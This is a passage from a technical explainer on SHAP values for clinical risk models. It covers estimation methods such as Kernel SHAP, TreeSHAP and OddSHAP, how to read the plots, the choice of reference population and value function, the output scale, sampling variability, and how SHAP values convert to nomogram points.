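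A simple way to reduce the error is to pair each sampled coalition with its complement, which contains all the other predictors. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling gives exact SHAP values if no interaction involves more than two predictors and there are enough different coalitions to fit the regression.

The same trick works for a method that samples arrival orders instead of coalitions and pairs each order with its reverse. In the A-and-B model, the order A, B gives 1 and 1.5, the reverse gives 1.5 and 1, and the averages are already correct. Another advantage of this method is that a complicated interaction among some predictors does not disturb the values of the others. In one of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples, a predictor had an exact value of −0.8153. A single order and its reverse reproduced it, while Kernel SHAP with 100 random pairs gave −0.8593. But each order requires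 more model evaluations, and in another example, with ten predictors, Kernel SHAP was more accurate for the same amount of computing. Mayer and Wüthrich do not find either method clearly better.

*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why pairing helps. Shapley values depend only on half the difference between each coalition's value and its complement's value, and pairing removes everything else from the regression. In the A-and-B model, these half-differences are −1.25 with nothing known, 0 with one predictor known and 1.25 with both known, so each predictor adds 1.25 in either order.

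Their own method, OddSHAP, first fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions to find the important interactions. It then fits a regression that includes those interactions but leaves out terms that cannot affect the SHAP values. On data from the US health survey NHANES, with 79 predictors and about 5,900 sampled coalitions, its mean squared error was about a tenth that of Leverage SHAP, an improved form of Kernel SHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank across eight data sets, although another method did better on a cancer data set with 30 predictors.

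Leverage SHAP changes only how the program samples coalitions. As *PolySHAP* (2026) describes it, the program first picks a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random coalition of that size. With this method, the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of predictors.

### TreeSHAP

For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues followed Kernel SHAP with TreeSHAP, which avoids sampling by computing the coalition values directly from the trees.

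The invented decision tree from the first section splits patients aged 65 or over by diabetes and younger ones by systolic pressure. Suppose 30% of the training patients are 65 or over, 20% of those have diabetes, and 40% of the younger ones have a pressure of 140 or above. At each fork, TreeSHAP follows the patient's branch if the predictor tested there is known. Otherwise, it follows both branches and averages their predictions, weighted by the share of training patients who took each. When no predictors are known, this gives the average prediction of 16.26%.

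Because of additivity, each leaf can be treated as a game of its own. The 45% leaf is for older patients with diabetes. It contributes 0.3 × 0.2 × 45 = 2.7 percentage points when neither predictor is known, 9 when only age is known, 13.5 when only diabetes is known and 45 when both are. Age therefore adds 6.3 if it comes first and 31.5 if it comes second, an average of 18.9. The other leaves work the same way:

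| Leaf | Age | Diabetes | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over, diabetes (45%) | 18.90 | 23.40 | 0 |
| 65 or over, no diabetes (25%) | 7.00 | −13.00 | 0 |
| Under 65, pressure 140 or above (15%) | −7.35 | 0 | 3.15 |
| Under 65, pressure below 140 (8%) | −1.68 | 0 | −1.68 |
| SHAP value | 16.87 | 10.40 | 1.47 |

The SHAP values add up to 28.74 percentage points, which raises the prediction from 16.26% to the patient's 45%. Pressure gets 1.47 of those points even though this patient's path through the tree has no split on pressure. This is because, in coalitions where age is unknown, the average includes the younger branch, where a pressure of 150 leads to the higher of the two leaves.

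A leaf involves only the predictors on the path to it, at most six at XGBoost's default depth. TreeSHAP doesn't have to list the coalitions of those predictors, because a leaf's contribution is a product with one factor per predictor. The algorithm can instead keep one running total for each coalition size and update the totals at every split. The work per patient is roughly proportional to trees × leaves per tree × depth². For 500 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, that is about 1.2 million small steps, regardless of how many predictors the data set has.

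The result has no sampling error, but it is exact only for this way of handling unknown predictors, called path-dependent. Another version of TreeSHAP uses the interventional value function and runs through actual reference patients, which takes more computation. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the standard SHAP package for Python allows only 100 of them. The new algorithm in that paper processes the reference patients once, before explaining any predictions, so a larger reference population adds little computation. It handles deep trees poorly because part of the computation triples with each extra level.

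Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, found that rounding error also made the original algorithm unstable on trees more than 32 forks deep. Their replacement treats every other predictor as known with probability p, calculates the average contribution, and then averages that over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the A-and-B model, A adds 1 if B is unknown and 1.5 if B is known, so its average contribution is 1 + 0.5p. Averaging this over p gives 1.25, the same as before. For a tree, the contribution is a polynomial in p, and eight well-chosen values of p are enough to average it to the precision the software can store. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) had introduced an equivalent calculation a few months earlier, though not for interactions.

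In 12 tests on an ordinary processor, the new method was between 1.06 and 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP. It was up to 58 times as fast at computing interaction values for pairs of predictors. XGBoost (2026) adopted it in version 3.3.0. Users with small models will hardly notice the difference, because TreeSHAP already explained 1,000 rows in under 0.05 seconds for the smallest ensembles tested. For an ensemble of 10,000 deep trees, the time fell from 52 seconds to under 6.

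A similar calculation works for some regression models on scales where they are not additive. For example, a Cox model's relative hazard is a product with one factor per predictor. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, explained a Cox model of brain tumour survival with 396,065 predictors in 0.36 seconds per patient on a graphics card, compared with 311 seconds for the full calculation. The user sets the largest acceptable error, and the program works out how many values of p it needs. This error limit does not cover rounding or the error from using only 30 reference patients. The method also handles logistic regression on the odds scale, but nobody knows an efficient general way to compute exact SHAP values on the probability scale.

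### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot explains one patient's prediction. It starts at the base value, and each bar begins where the previous one ended. For the example patient, the bars could run from −1.52 to −1.22 (pressure), then to −0.62 (age) and to 0.10 (diabetes). Software usually sorts the bars by size. Each bar's length is an average over all orders, so the bars do not represent a sequence of events. In the A-and-B model, both bars would be 1.25 long, although learning about A first moves the log-odds by only 1.

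A beeswarm plot, also called a summary plot, shows many patients at once. Each predictor has a row with one dot per patient. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the patient's value of the predictor is low (blue) or high (red). In the invented model, the diabetes row would have a large clump of blue dots at −0.18 and a smaller clump of red dots at 0.72. The age row would run from −1.2 at age 40 to 1.2 at age 80, changing gradually from blue to red.

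*Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) shows these plots for 1,534 stroke patients at a Japanese hospital. The boosted-tree model used 1,714 predictors from the day of admission to estimate whether a patient would be significantly disabled at discharge. The top row was the NIHSS, a stroke severity score. Its SHAP values spanned about 0.8 log-odds, so the NIHSS could multiply the odds of a bad outcome by about 2.2.

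A dependence plot shows one predictor in more detail, with each patient's value on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis. For a linear model, the dots form a straight line that crosses zero at the predictor's mean and has the coefficient as its slope. Nohara and colleagues' plot for the NIHSS instead showed a threshold at a score of three. Patients with the same score also had different SHAP values, a sign of interactions.

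A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values shows one number for each predictor, the average of its SHAP values ignoring their sign. *Multi-horizon machine learning for population-level hypertension risk stratification in the UK Biobank* ranks predictors with TreeSHAP and lists the top 15 for each time horizon. In the invented model, if age and pressure are normally distributed, the averages are 0.48 for age, 0.29 for diabetes and 0.24 for pressure. The chart does not show whether a predictor raises or lowers the risk, or whether it has a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people.

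Nohara and colleagues prefer to rank predictors by the variance of their SHAP values, which gives more weight to large effects in a few patients. Suppose a condition affects 1% of patients and adds 3 to their log-odds. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 0.06, a quarter of that for pressure, but the standard deviation of its SHAP values (the square root of the variance) is 0.30, about the same as for pressure.

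Either ranking can understate the importance of something measured by several variables. In the stroke data, ten scores described how well patients managed everyday activities. When Nohara and colleagues added up each patient's SHAP values for all ten, the group ranked second, after the NIHSS.

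## Which choices change a SHAP value?

The example patient's SHAP values were 0.72 for diabetes, 0.60 for age and 0.30 for systolic pressure. Several other sets of values would also be correct for the same patient and model. Shapley's formula gives a single answer only after the analyst chooses which patients to compare with, how to fill in the unknown predictors and which form of the output to explain. SHAP software has defaults for all three choices, so analysts can easily make them without noticing.

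### The reference population

Suppose a diabetes clinic explains the invented model's predictions with its own patients as the reference population. Everyone there has diabetes, so the mean of that predictor is 1, and the example patient's value for it is 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0. The base value rises from −1.52 to −0.80. If the clinic's patients are also older than the general population, the value for age shrinks as well:

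| Reference population | Base value | Diabetes | Age | Systolic pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | −1.52 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Everyone has diabetes | −0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Everyone has diabetes, mean age 65 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Every row adds up to a log-odds of 0.10, which corresponds to a risk of 52.5%. Diabetes distinguishes this patient from the general population but not from the other patients at the clinic.

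Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show the same effect in a neural network that predicts death within fifteen years from US health survey data. They explained the prediction for a 74-year-old man twice. His age and sex stood out when he was compared with everyone in the survey, which includes many women and younger people. When he was compared with other older men, his sex had no effect and his age had less. His physical activity mattered much more, because older people are less active than the general population. They doubt that an epidemiologist would compare such a man with the general population. They recommend grouping reference patients by meaningful characteristics that patients cannot change, such as age and sex.

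Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, similarly recommend starting from the clinical question and choosing the reference to fit it. One of their examples is a model of cardiovascular disease that adds cholesterol, measured relative to the recommended limit, to fasting blood sugar. The patient's value is zero for both. The population averages are 0.5 and 1.5, so the SHAP values are −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar. The model treats the two predictors identically, so the SHAP value for blood sugar is three times as large only because the patient is further from the average.

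A predictor that the model uses can have a SHAP value of zero. Ter-Minassian and colleagues describe a model with a positive output only for patients who are both male and eligible for surgery. If the reference population is all male, the SHAP value for sex is zero, although the model would give different outputs for eligible men and women.

Some methods use a single reference patient instead of a population, which makes the calculation faster. However, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the explanation fundamentally. Even the average patient can be a poor reference, because the prediction for that patient may differ from the average prediction. In the invented decision tree, the average patient, aged 60 with a pressure of 135, gets a prediction of 8%, while the average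 prediction is 16.26%. Using this patient as the reference, the SHAP values for the example patient would have to add up to 37 percentage points instead of 28.74.

### Filling in the unknown predictors

The conditional value function fills in the unknown predictors based on the known values, whereas the interventional one fills them in independently of those values, so the two can give different SHAP values when predictors are correlated.

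Suppose a model's output is x₁. The data also contain x₂, which the model does not use. Both predictors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The patient has a value of 1 for both.

| Known predictors | Interventional average output | Conditional average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

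Only the third row differs. People with an x₂ of 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8, so learning x₂ first raises the conditional average from 0 to 0.8. Learning it second adds nothing, so the conditional SHAP value of x₂ is the average of 0.8 and 0, which is 0.4. The conditional value of x₁ is the average of 1 and 0.2, which is 0.6. The interventional values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional values. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs someone can set. Setting one input doesn't change the others, so the values of the unknown inputs should be drawn from the whole population. Changing x₂ would never change the output, so they consider it a flaw to give x₂ any credit. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional value function and used the interventional one as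 an easier approximation, but Janzing and colleagues think the interventional one is the correct definition.

Aas and colleagues take the opposite view. They want to estimate the conditional values more accurately, and warn that treating correlated predictors as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

One argument for conditional values is that interventional values depend on predictions for people who cannot exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where the calculation may combine "never married" with "husband". The training data contain nobody like that, so the model's prediction for such a person could be almost anything.

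In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much harm this does. They generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 predictors that normally agree with one another. In 1% of the cases, the first five predictors disagreed with the rest, and a model learned to detect these outliers perfectly. A correct explanation should give the five largest values to those five predictors. Interventional explanations failed for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often. However, Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their artificial data, which makes conditional values much easier to compute than they are for real patients.

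In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then adjusted it to depend less on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the interventional value for sex dropped to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. They conclude that interventional values can conceal bias.

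Ter-Minassian and colleagues worry about the reverse. If a model's output depends only on whether the patient is male, and men are more often eligible for surgery, conditional values attribute part of the effect of sex to eligibility, which makes the model look fairer than it is. The two groups of researchers are concerned with different kinds of unfairness. Interventional values help to check whether changing the recorded sex would change the output. Conditional values also detect when a model never uses sex directly but treats men and women differently through other predictors.

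### "True to the model" or "true to the data"

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between interventional and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call interventional values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". In a linear model of five-year mortality that did not use body mass index, the interventional value for body mass index was always zero. The conditional values gave it some credit and gave less to the four predictors the model did use.

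"True to the Model or True to the Data?" supports interventional values with the example of a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Its experiment used a logistic regression for loan default and set each applicant's highest-ranked predictors to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when predictors were ranked by interventional values than by conditional values. This result was close to guaranteed, because a predictor's interventional value in a linear model is exactly the amount by which the log-odds fall when that predictor is set to its mean.

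Their case for conditional values is more informative. Using gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one predictor from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values found more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values. But when they fitted an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated predictors, interventional values did about as well. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the estimation needed for the conditional values took six hours.

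Neither slogan is quite accurate. Interventional values also depend on the data, through the population averages, as the cholesterol example shows. Conditional values explain the model's output, so they will not show a relationship in the data that the model has missed, as Ter-Minassian and colleagues point out. To justify a clinical decision, they prefer a third kind of Shapley value, which uses a diagram of causes and effects, but only when doctors know enough to draw the diagram.

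In *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023) prefer to show both how the model uses a predictor and how the predictors depend on each other. They imagine a court where x₁ is a previous offence and x₂ is race, and a hospital where x₁ is a high heart rate and x₂ is obesity. In both settings the model uses only x₁. The defendant needs to see that race plays no direct part in the prediction, whereas the patient may want to know that obesity goes together with a high heart rate. Michiels and colleagues therefore split each conditional value into a direct part and an indirect part that comes through correlated predictors. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional value of 0.6 for x₁ is all direct and the 0.4 for x₂ is all indirect. The interventional value for x₁ is 1, not 0.6, so a reader cannot recover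 the interventional explanation from the split.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Computing one for the example patient requires estimating, for example, how blood pressure varies among 70-year-olds with diabetes, and a data set may contain only a few such patients. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds conditional values highly sensitive to sparse data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to improve these estimates with large models made for tabular data. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) criticise both value functions and propose a compromise that keeps the interventional approach but evaluates the model only on realistic combinations of predictors.

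For most users, the software determines which value function is used. Kernel SHAP uses the interventional one, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes TreeSHAP with the same function. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP accounts for some of the correlation between predictors through the share of patients who take each branch of a tree, so it is neither interventional nor fully conditional. In a test by Frye and colleagues, its values were closer to the interventional ones. Interventional values are the natural choice for a doctor who wants to know how a calculator used the numbers typed into it, unless the predictors are so closely related that most of the combinations of values are unrealistic.

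### The scale of the output

A risk model's output can be a log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision, and each has its own SHAP values. Take a model with two yes-or-no predictors and no interaction:

log-odds = −4 + 2A + 2B

Suppose two predictors, A and B, are independent and each occurs in half the population. The predicted risk is 1.8% with neither, 11.9% with one and 50% with both. If doctors treat patients whose risk is at least 30%, only those with both predictors get treatment.

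| Output | Base value | A's value in a patient with A and B | A's value in a patient with A only | B's value in a patient with A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Probability | 0.189 | 0.155 | 0.086 | −0.155 |
| Treatment (1 = yes) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 |

On the log-odds scale, A's SHAP value is 1.0 for every patient who has A. On the probability scale, it is almost twice as large when B is present as when B is absent, because the risk curve is steeper there. A patient with A but not B has an average prediction on the log-odds scale, where the two SHAP values cancel out. On the probability scale, the same patient's predicted risk is 7 percentage points below average, because B's absence lowers it more than A's presence raises it.

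*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) analyses mathematically how SHAP values differ when a model's output is expressed as log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision. It covers models with two independent, normally distributed predictors. The base value, the sign of a predictor's SHAP value and the most important predictor can all change with the scale. A patient who is average on both predictors has SHAP values of zero in log-odds, but usually not in probability. SHAP values for a yes-or-no decision can also jump when a tiny change in a predictor moves the patient across the decision threshold.

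Most people find probabilities easier to understand than log-odds, but when the model is nearly certain, a large change in log-odds changes the probability only slightly. In one example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one of two overlapping pieces of evidence lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. A SHAP chart's scale may also depend on the type of model, with log-odds for a boosted ensemble and probabilities for a random forest.

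Even on the log-odds scale, a SHAP value depends on what the program averages. It can average the log-odds over the reference patients, or average their probabilities and convert the result to log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the two methods generally give different results. For the patient with both predictors, A has a value of 1.0 if the program averages log-odds and 0.73 if it averages probabilities first.

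### The fitted model and correlated predictors

Two models can predict equally well and still use the predictors differently. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four models to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from people who had not. They used ten predictors and data on 1,500 people from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and kept 20% of the data for testing. The four models had similar accuracy but different SHAP rankings. Body mass index ranked last in the decision tree and the logistic regression, seventh in a support vector machine (a classifier that fits a boundary between the two groups) and third in a boosted-tree model. The ranks of alcohol consumption and waist-to-hip ratio also differed between models.

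The four models clearly disagreed on the lower-ranked predictors. Salih and colleagues say that all four agreed on the top three, but that cannot be entirely true if body mass index was third in one model and last in two others. They attribute part of the disagreement to collinearity, meaning that predictors carry overlapping information. For example, body mass index and high cholesterol were correlated in their data.

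In the example with x₁ and x₂, three models could output x₁, x₂ or the average of the two. All three predict 1 for a patient with a 1 for both predictors. The interventional value for x₁ is 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The conditional values for x₁ vary much less, at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. With either method, the values for x₁ and x₂ add up to 1 in all three models. This is a good reason to report one total for closely related predictors, as Nohara and colleagues did for their ten scores of everyday activities.

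Salih and colleagues recommend comparing several models when predictors are collinear. They also score stability by removing the top predictor, refitting the model and measuring how much the ranking of the others changes. A stable ranking is easier to reproduce, but it can still describe the disease poorly.

### Sampling error and refitting

Even with every choice fixed, a program that draws a random sample of reference patients can give different values each time. If it draws 100 people from the invented population, the mean age will typically be off by about a year, which changes the example patient's value for age by 0.06, and the value for diabetes will typically be off by about 0.04. If age and diabetes are unrelated, about 4% of such samples would rank age above diabetes. With 1,000 people, this would practically never happen. Refitting the model can also change the ranking. If the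 coefficient for diabetes came out at 0.7 instead of 0.9, the value for diabetes would be 0.56 and age would rank first.

In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much SHAP values vary with the reference sample drawn. They used a neural network that predicts death in intensive care, with data on 44,918 admissions, and drew 100 reference samples of each size. With samples of 100, which the SHAP documentation suggests is enough, the value for age had a typical error of about 0.11 per patient, where the prediction itself lies between 0 and 1. With samples of 1,000, the typical error was about 0.03. These errors correspond to total variances of 153 and 11 over 13,476 patients.

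The overall ranking of the predictors became more stable too. Yuan and colleagues scored the similarity of two rankings by how often the same predictors followed one another, with 1 for identical order. The average score rose from 0.43 to 0.64. Predictors in the middle of the ranking changed places more often than those at the top or bottom. Yuan and colleagues advise using as large a reference sample as possible, perhaps the whole training set, though computing time grows in proportion to the sample's size.

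*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how much SHAP values changed after refitting the model and after drawing a new reference sample. Refitting usually changed the values more on small data sets, while drawing another 100 reference cases changed them more on large ones. With a neural network for 45,000 borrowers, two runs of Kernel SHAP on the same model and borrower ranked different predictors first 43% of the time. With a data set of 392 people for predicting diabetes, the usual top predictor stayed first in about 96% of runs. One likely reason for this stability is that each reference sample of 100 people was almost a third of the training data, so the samples overlapped heavily.

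In the loan data, the SHAP values usually changed little between runs. The order of the predictors changed because several had similar values, so a small error was enough to swap them. Rankings could change even when the prediction was confident, with a predicted probability above 90% or below 10%.

One common way to get steadier SHAP values is to replace the reference patients with a few weighted cluster averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the differences between runs. But in the loan data, values computed with cluster averages were roughly three to eight times as far from the values computed with the full training set as those computed with random samples.

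## When do SHAP values and nomogram points say the same thing?

Nomogram points and SHAP values carry the same information about a patient if the model is additive on the log-odds scale and the SHAP values are interventional ones on that scale. A reader can then convert one to the other by changing the unit and adding a constant for each predictor. The two can still rank the same patient's predictors differently because they measure contributions from different baselines. The conversion does not work if the model contains interactions.

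### Converting one into the other

In an additive model, each predictor contributes an amount to the log-odds that depends only on its own value. For age in the invented model, this amount is 0.06 × age. A nomogram subtracts the lowest contribution in the plotted range, and SHAP subtracts the average contribution in the reference population. The difference between the two results is therefore a constant:

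contribution above the lowest = SHAP value + (average contribution − lowest contribution)

The part in brackets is the shift, which is the same for every patient. Dividing the result by 0.024, the log-odds per point in this model, gives the points on the chart.

For age, the average contribution is 3.6 and the lowest is 2.4, so the shift is 1.20. The example patient's SHAP value of 0.60 becomes 0.60 + 1.20 = 1.80 log-odds, or 75 points. Multiplying 75 points by 0.024 log-odds per point gives 1.80, and subtracting 1.20 gives back the SHAP value of 0.60.

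| Predictor | SHAP value | Shift | Log-odds above the lowest | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 75.0 |
| Systolic pressure | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 41.7 |
| Diabetes | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 37.5 |
| Total | 1.62 | 2.08 | 3.70 | 154.2 |

The shifts add up to 2.08, which is the difference between the base value (−1.52) and the log-odds of a patient with zero points (−3.60). Both sums therefore equal 0.10, a risk of 52.5%.

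Readers can also do the conversion on the printed chart. The average contribution on the rulers is 50 points for age, 29.2 for pressure and 7.5 for diabetes. The example patient is above these averages by 25 points for age, 12.5 for pressure and 30 for diabetes. Multiplying these differences by 0.024 gives the SHAP values. A reader may therefore be able to work out SHAP values without software from a paper that prints a nomogram and the averages of its predictors.

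When a predictor has a curved effect, its average contribution usually differs from its contribution at the average value. For example, the earlier age curve rises five times as fast after 60, which raises the average contribution above the contribution at age 60. A 60-year-old in the invented population would therefore have a SHAP value of about −0.3 for age, even though 60 is exactly the average age.

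The shift cancels out when we compare two patients, or the same patient at two times. If the example patient's pressure were 130 instead of 150, its SHAP value would fall from 0.30 to −0.10 and its points from 41.7 to 25.0. Each change equals 0.40 log-odds and lowers the predicted risk to 42.6%.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2018), in *Explaining the Predictions of an Arbitrary Prediction Model*, proved that average-centred contributions are enough to rebuild the nomogram of any additive model. Their method sets one predictor to a chosen value, draws the others at random and averages the change in the output, so it does not need the model's equation. Repeating this for many values gives a curve for each predictor. For a logistic regression that predicted the winners of basketball matches from six statistics, the rebuilt model differed from the original by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error.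 The average-centred contribution is older than SHAP. They note that it is also called "situational importance", for which they cite a 1982 book on regression by Achen.

Their chapter also contains two charts of the same Titanic survival model with different zero points. For a man travelling in first class, the contributions add up to about 0.6 on one chart and −0.56 on the other, yet both charts give him a 45% chance of survival. On the second chart, being an adult contributes −0.44. Most passengers were adults, so averaging over the actual passengers would put this contribution close to zero. They probably averaged as if adults and children were equally common, which their proof allows. This doesn't change the prediction, but it means the contributions are not SHAP values for the people on the ship.

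### Why the order of the predictors changes

By points, the example patient's most important predictor is age, followed by pressure and then diabetes. By SHAP value, the order is diabetes, age, pressure. The orders differ because converting SHAP values to points adds a different shift for each predictor. The shift for diabetes is only 0.18 because 80% of the population do not have diabetes, which puts its average contribution close to the bottom of its ruler. The average age is in the middle of the age ruler, so every patient gets an extra 1.20 for age.

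Both orders are correct, but they involve different comparisons. The 75 points for age mean that the patient's log-odds are 1.80 higher than those of a 40-year-old with the same pressure who also has diabetes. The SHAP value of 0.60 means that the patient's log-odds are 0.60 higher than they would be at the population's average age. SHAP values are therefore useful for seeing what is unusual about this patient, and points for seeing how far each predictor is from its lowest-risk value.

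The difference is easier to see in a patient at low risk, such as a 55-year-old without diabetes whose systolic pressure is 130 and whose predicted risk is 10.9%. The SHAP values are all negative, at −0.30 for age, −0.18 for diabetes and −0.10 for pressure. The nomogram gives the same person 37.5 points for age, 25 for pressure and none for diabetes. The 37.5 points mean that this person's age raises the risk compared with a 40-year-old's, but a reader could miss that it lowers the risk compared with the average patient's.

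A nomogram doesn't have to start at the lowest contribution. Van Belle and Van Calster's software lets users choose a different contribution as zero. If zero represents an average patient, they suggest a colour scale with a clear midpoint, so that the reader can see which contributions are above or below it. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) includes a logistic regression chart for predicting death within a year of a heart transplant. Its points scale runs from −6 to 10, and each point is worth 0.1 log-odds. Because the scale includes negative points, zero cannot mean the lowest risk, and anyone who reads the chart like an ordinary nomogram will misjudge the effect of a predictor with few points.

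### The same reversal for the whole model

The two methods also rank predictors differently across all patients. A nomogram ranks them by ruler length, which depends on the lowest and highest contributions, whereas SHAP ranks them by mean absolute value, which depends on how far patients typically are from the average.

| Predictor | Length of ruler (log-odds) | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
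| Age | 2.4 | 0.48 |
| Systolic pressure | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 0.29 |

For age and pressure, we calculated the figures in the last column by assuming that both are roughly normally distributed. The average distance from the mean is then about 0.8 standard deviations, so the value for pressure is 0.02 × 15 × 0.8 = 0.24. For diabetes, one patient in five has a SHAP value of 0.72 and the others have −0.18, so the average absolute value is 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.18 = 0.29.

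Blood pressure has the longer scale because the nomogram covers readings from 100 to 180, a range of more than five standard deviations. Few patients are near either end. Diabetes is either present or absent, so every patient is at one end of its scale.

The ranking by SHAP value also depends on how common diabetes is. If half the population had it, its mean absolute SHAP value would be 0.45, almost as high as for age. Below a prevalence of about 16%, diabetes would rank below pressure, and the two rankings would agree. The diabetes ruler would be 0.9 long at any prevalence.

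Another common ranking uses standardised coefficients, which measure the change in log-odds per standard deviation of the predictor. Like SHAP, this ranking takes into account how much a predictor varies between patients, but it can give a different order. *Logistic regression withstands comparison with machine learning*, a study of cancer risk in thyroid nodules, ranked the predictors of a single logistic regression both ways. The rank correlation was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical orders. One possible reason for the difference is that mean absolute SHAP values shrink faster than standardised coefficients when a yes-or-no predictor becomes rare. If the prevalence of diabetes fell from 20% to 1%, its standardised coefficient would fall from 0.36 to 0.09 and its mean absolute SHAP value from 0.29 to 0.02.

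### The recovery theorem

The conversion also works for additive models with curves, which are called generalized additive models (GAMs). Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that SHAP values recover a GAM's curves exactly if it has no interactions. A predictor's SHAP value is then the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height.

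The theorem holds for interventional SHAP values however strongly the predictors are correlated. For conditional values, it holds if the predictors are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg show why the conditional values need this restriction. Their example model is x₁ + x₂, where the two predictors are correlated and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation is 0.8, the conditional SHAP value of x₁ is 1.4x₁ − 0.4x₂. This value is 1.0 for a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, but 1.8 for a patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. x₁ adds 1 to the model's output in both patients, but one position on a nomogram's ruler can't match both SHAP values.

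The SHAP values also have to be computed on the scale where the model is additive. For logistic regression, that scale is the log-odds, so SHAP values on the probability scale do not convert into points.

To test whether ordinary software comes close to the theorem's result, Bordt and von Luxburg fitted a GAM to US census data on travel to work and explained it using Kernel SHAP with its default settings. They plotted the result for one predictor, a code for the area where each person works. The GAM's curve for this predictor has sudden steps, and the SHAP values lay almost exactly on it. The plot covers only one predictor in one model, but the same should hold for other predictors and other additive models, because each known predictor in an additive model changes a coalition's average output by a fixed amount. The regression in Kernel SHAP therefore fits perfectly, and sampling the coalitions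 adds no error.

Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a SHAP value does not describe how the model behaves for similar patients, though it is often read that way. For example, a patient on a flat step far above the average has a large SHAP value, even though a small change in the predictor would not change the prediction.

Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proved a similar result for boosted trees. If a predictor has no interactions, each tree either splits only on that predictor or never uses it. The predictor's SHAP value is zero in the trees that never use it and depends only on the predictor's own value in the others, so the sum across trees is a single curve. The proof covers both interventional and path-dependent TreeSHAP, and it applies to one predictor at a time, even if the others interact.

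Mayer's example uses 82,017 artificial insurance claims from injured workers. The first model has 484 trees with one fork each, so it is additive on the log scale of expected cost. Mayer compared its SHAP values with a partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction if every person in the data had the same value of a predictor. The two differed only by a vertical shift. In both, being female raised the log of the expected cost by 0.32, which raises the expected cost by about 38%.

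Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out the converse of the theorem in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. If every SHAP value depends only on its own predictor, the model must be additive, because the prediction is the base value plus the sum of the SHAP values. A related theorem in *InstaSHAP* (2025) limits the success of SHAP to families of models without interactions.

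### Where the match breaks

The model with two yes-or-no predictors shows what an interaction does to the conversion:

log-odds = −3 + A + B + 2AB

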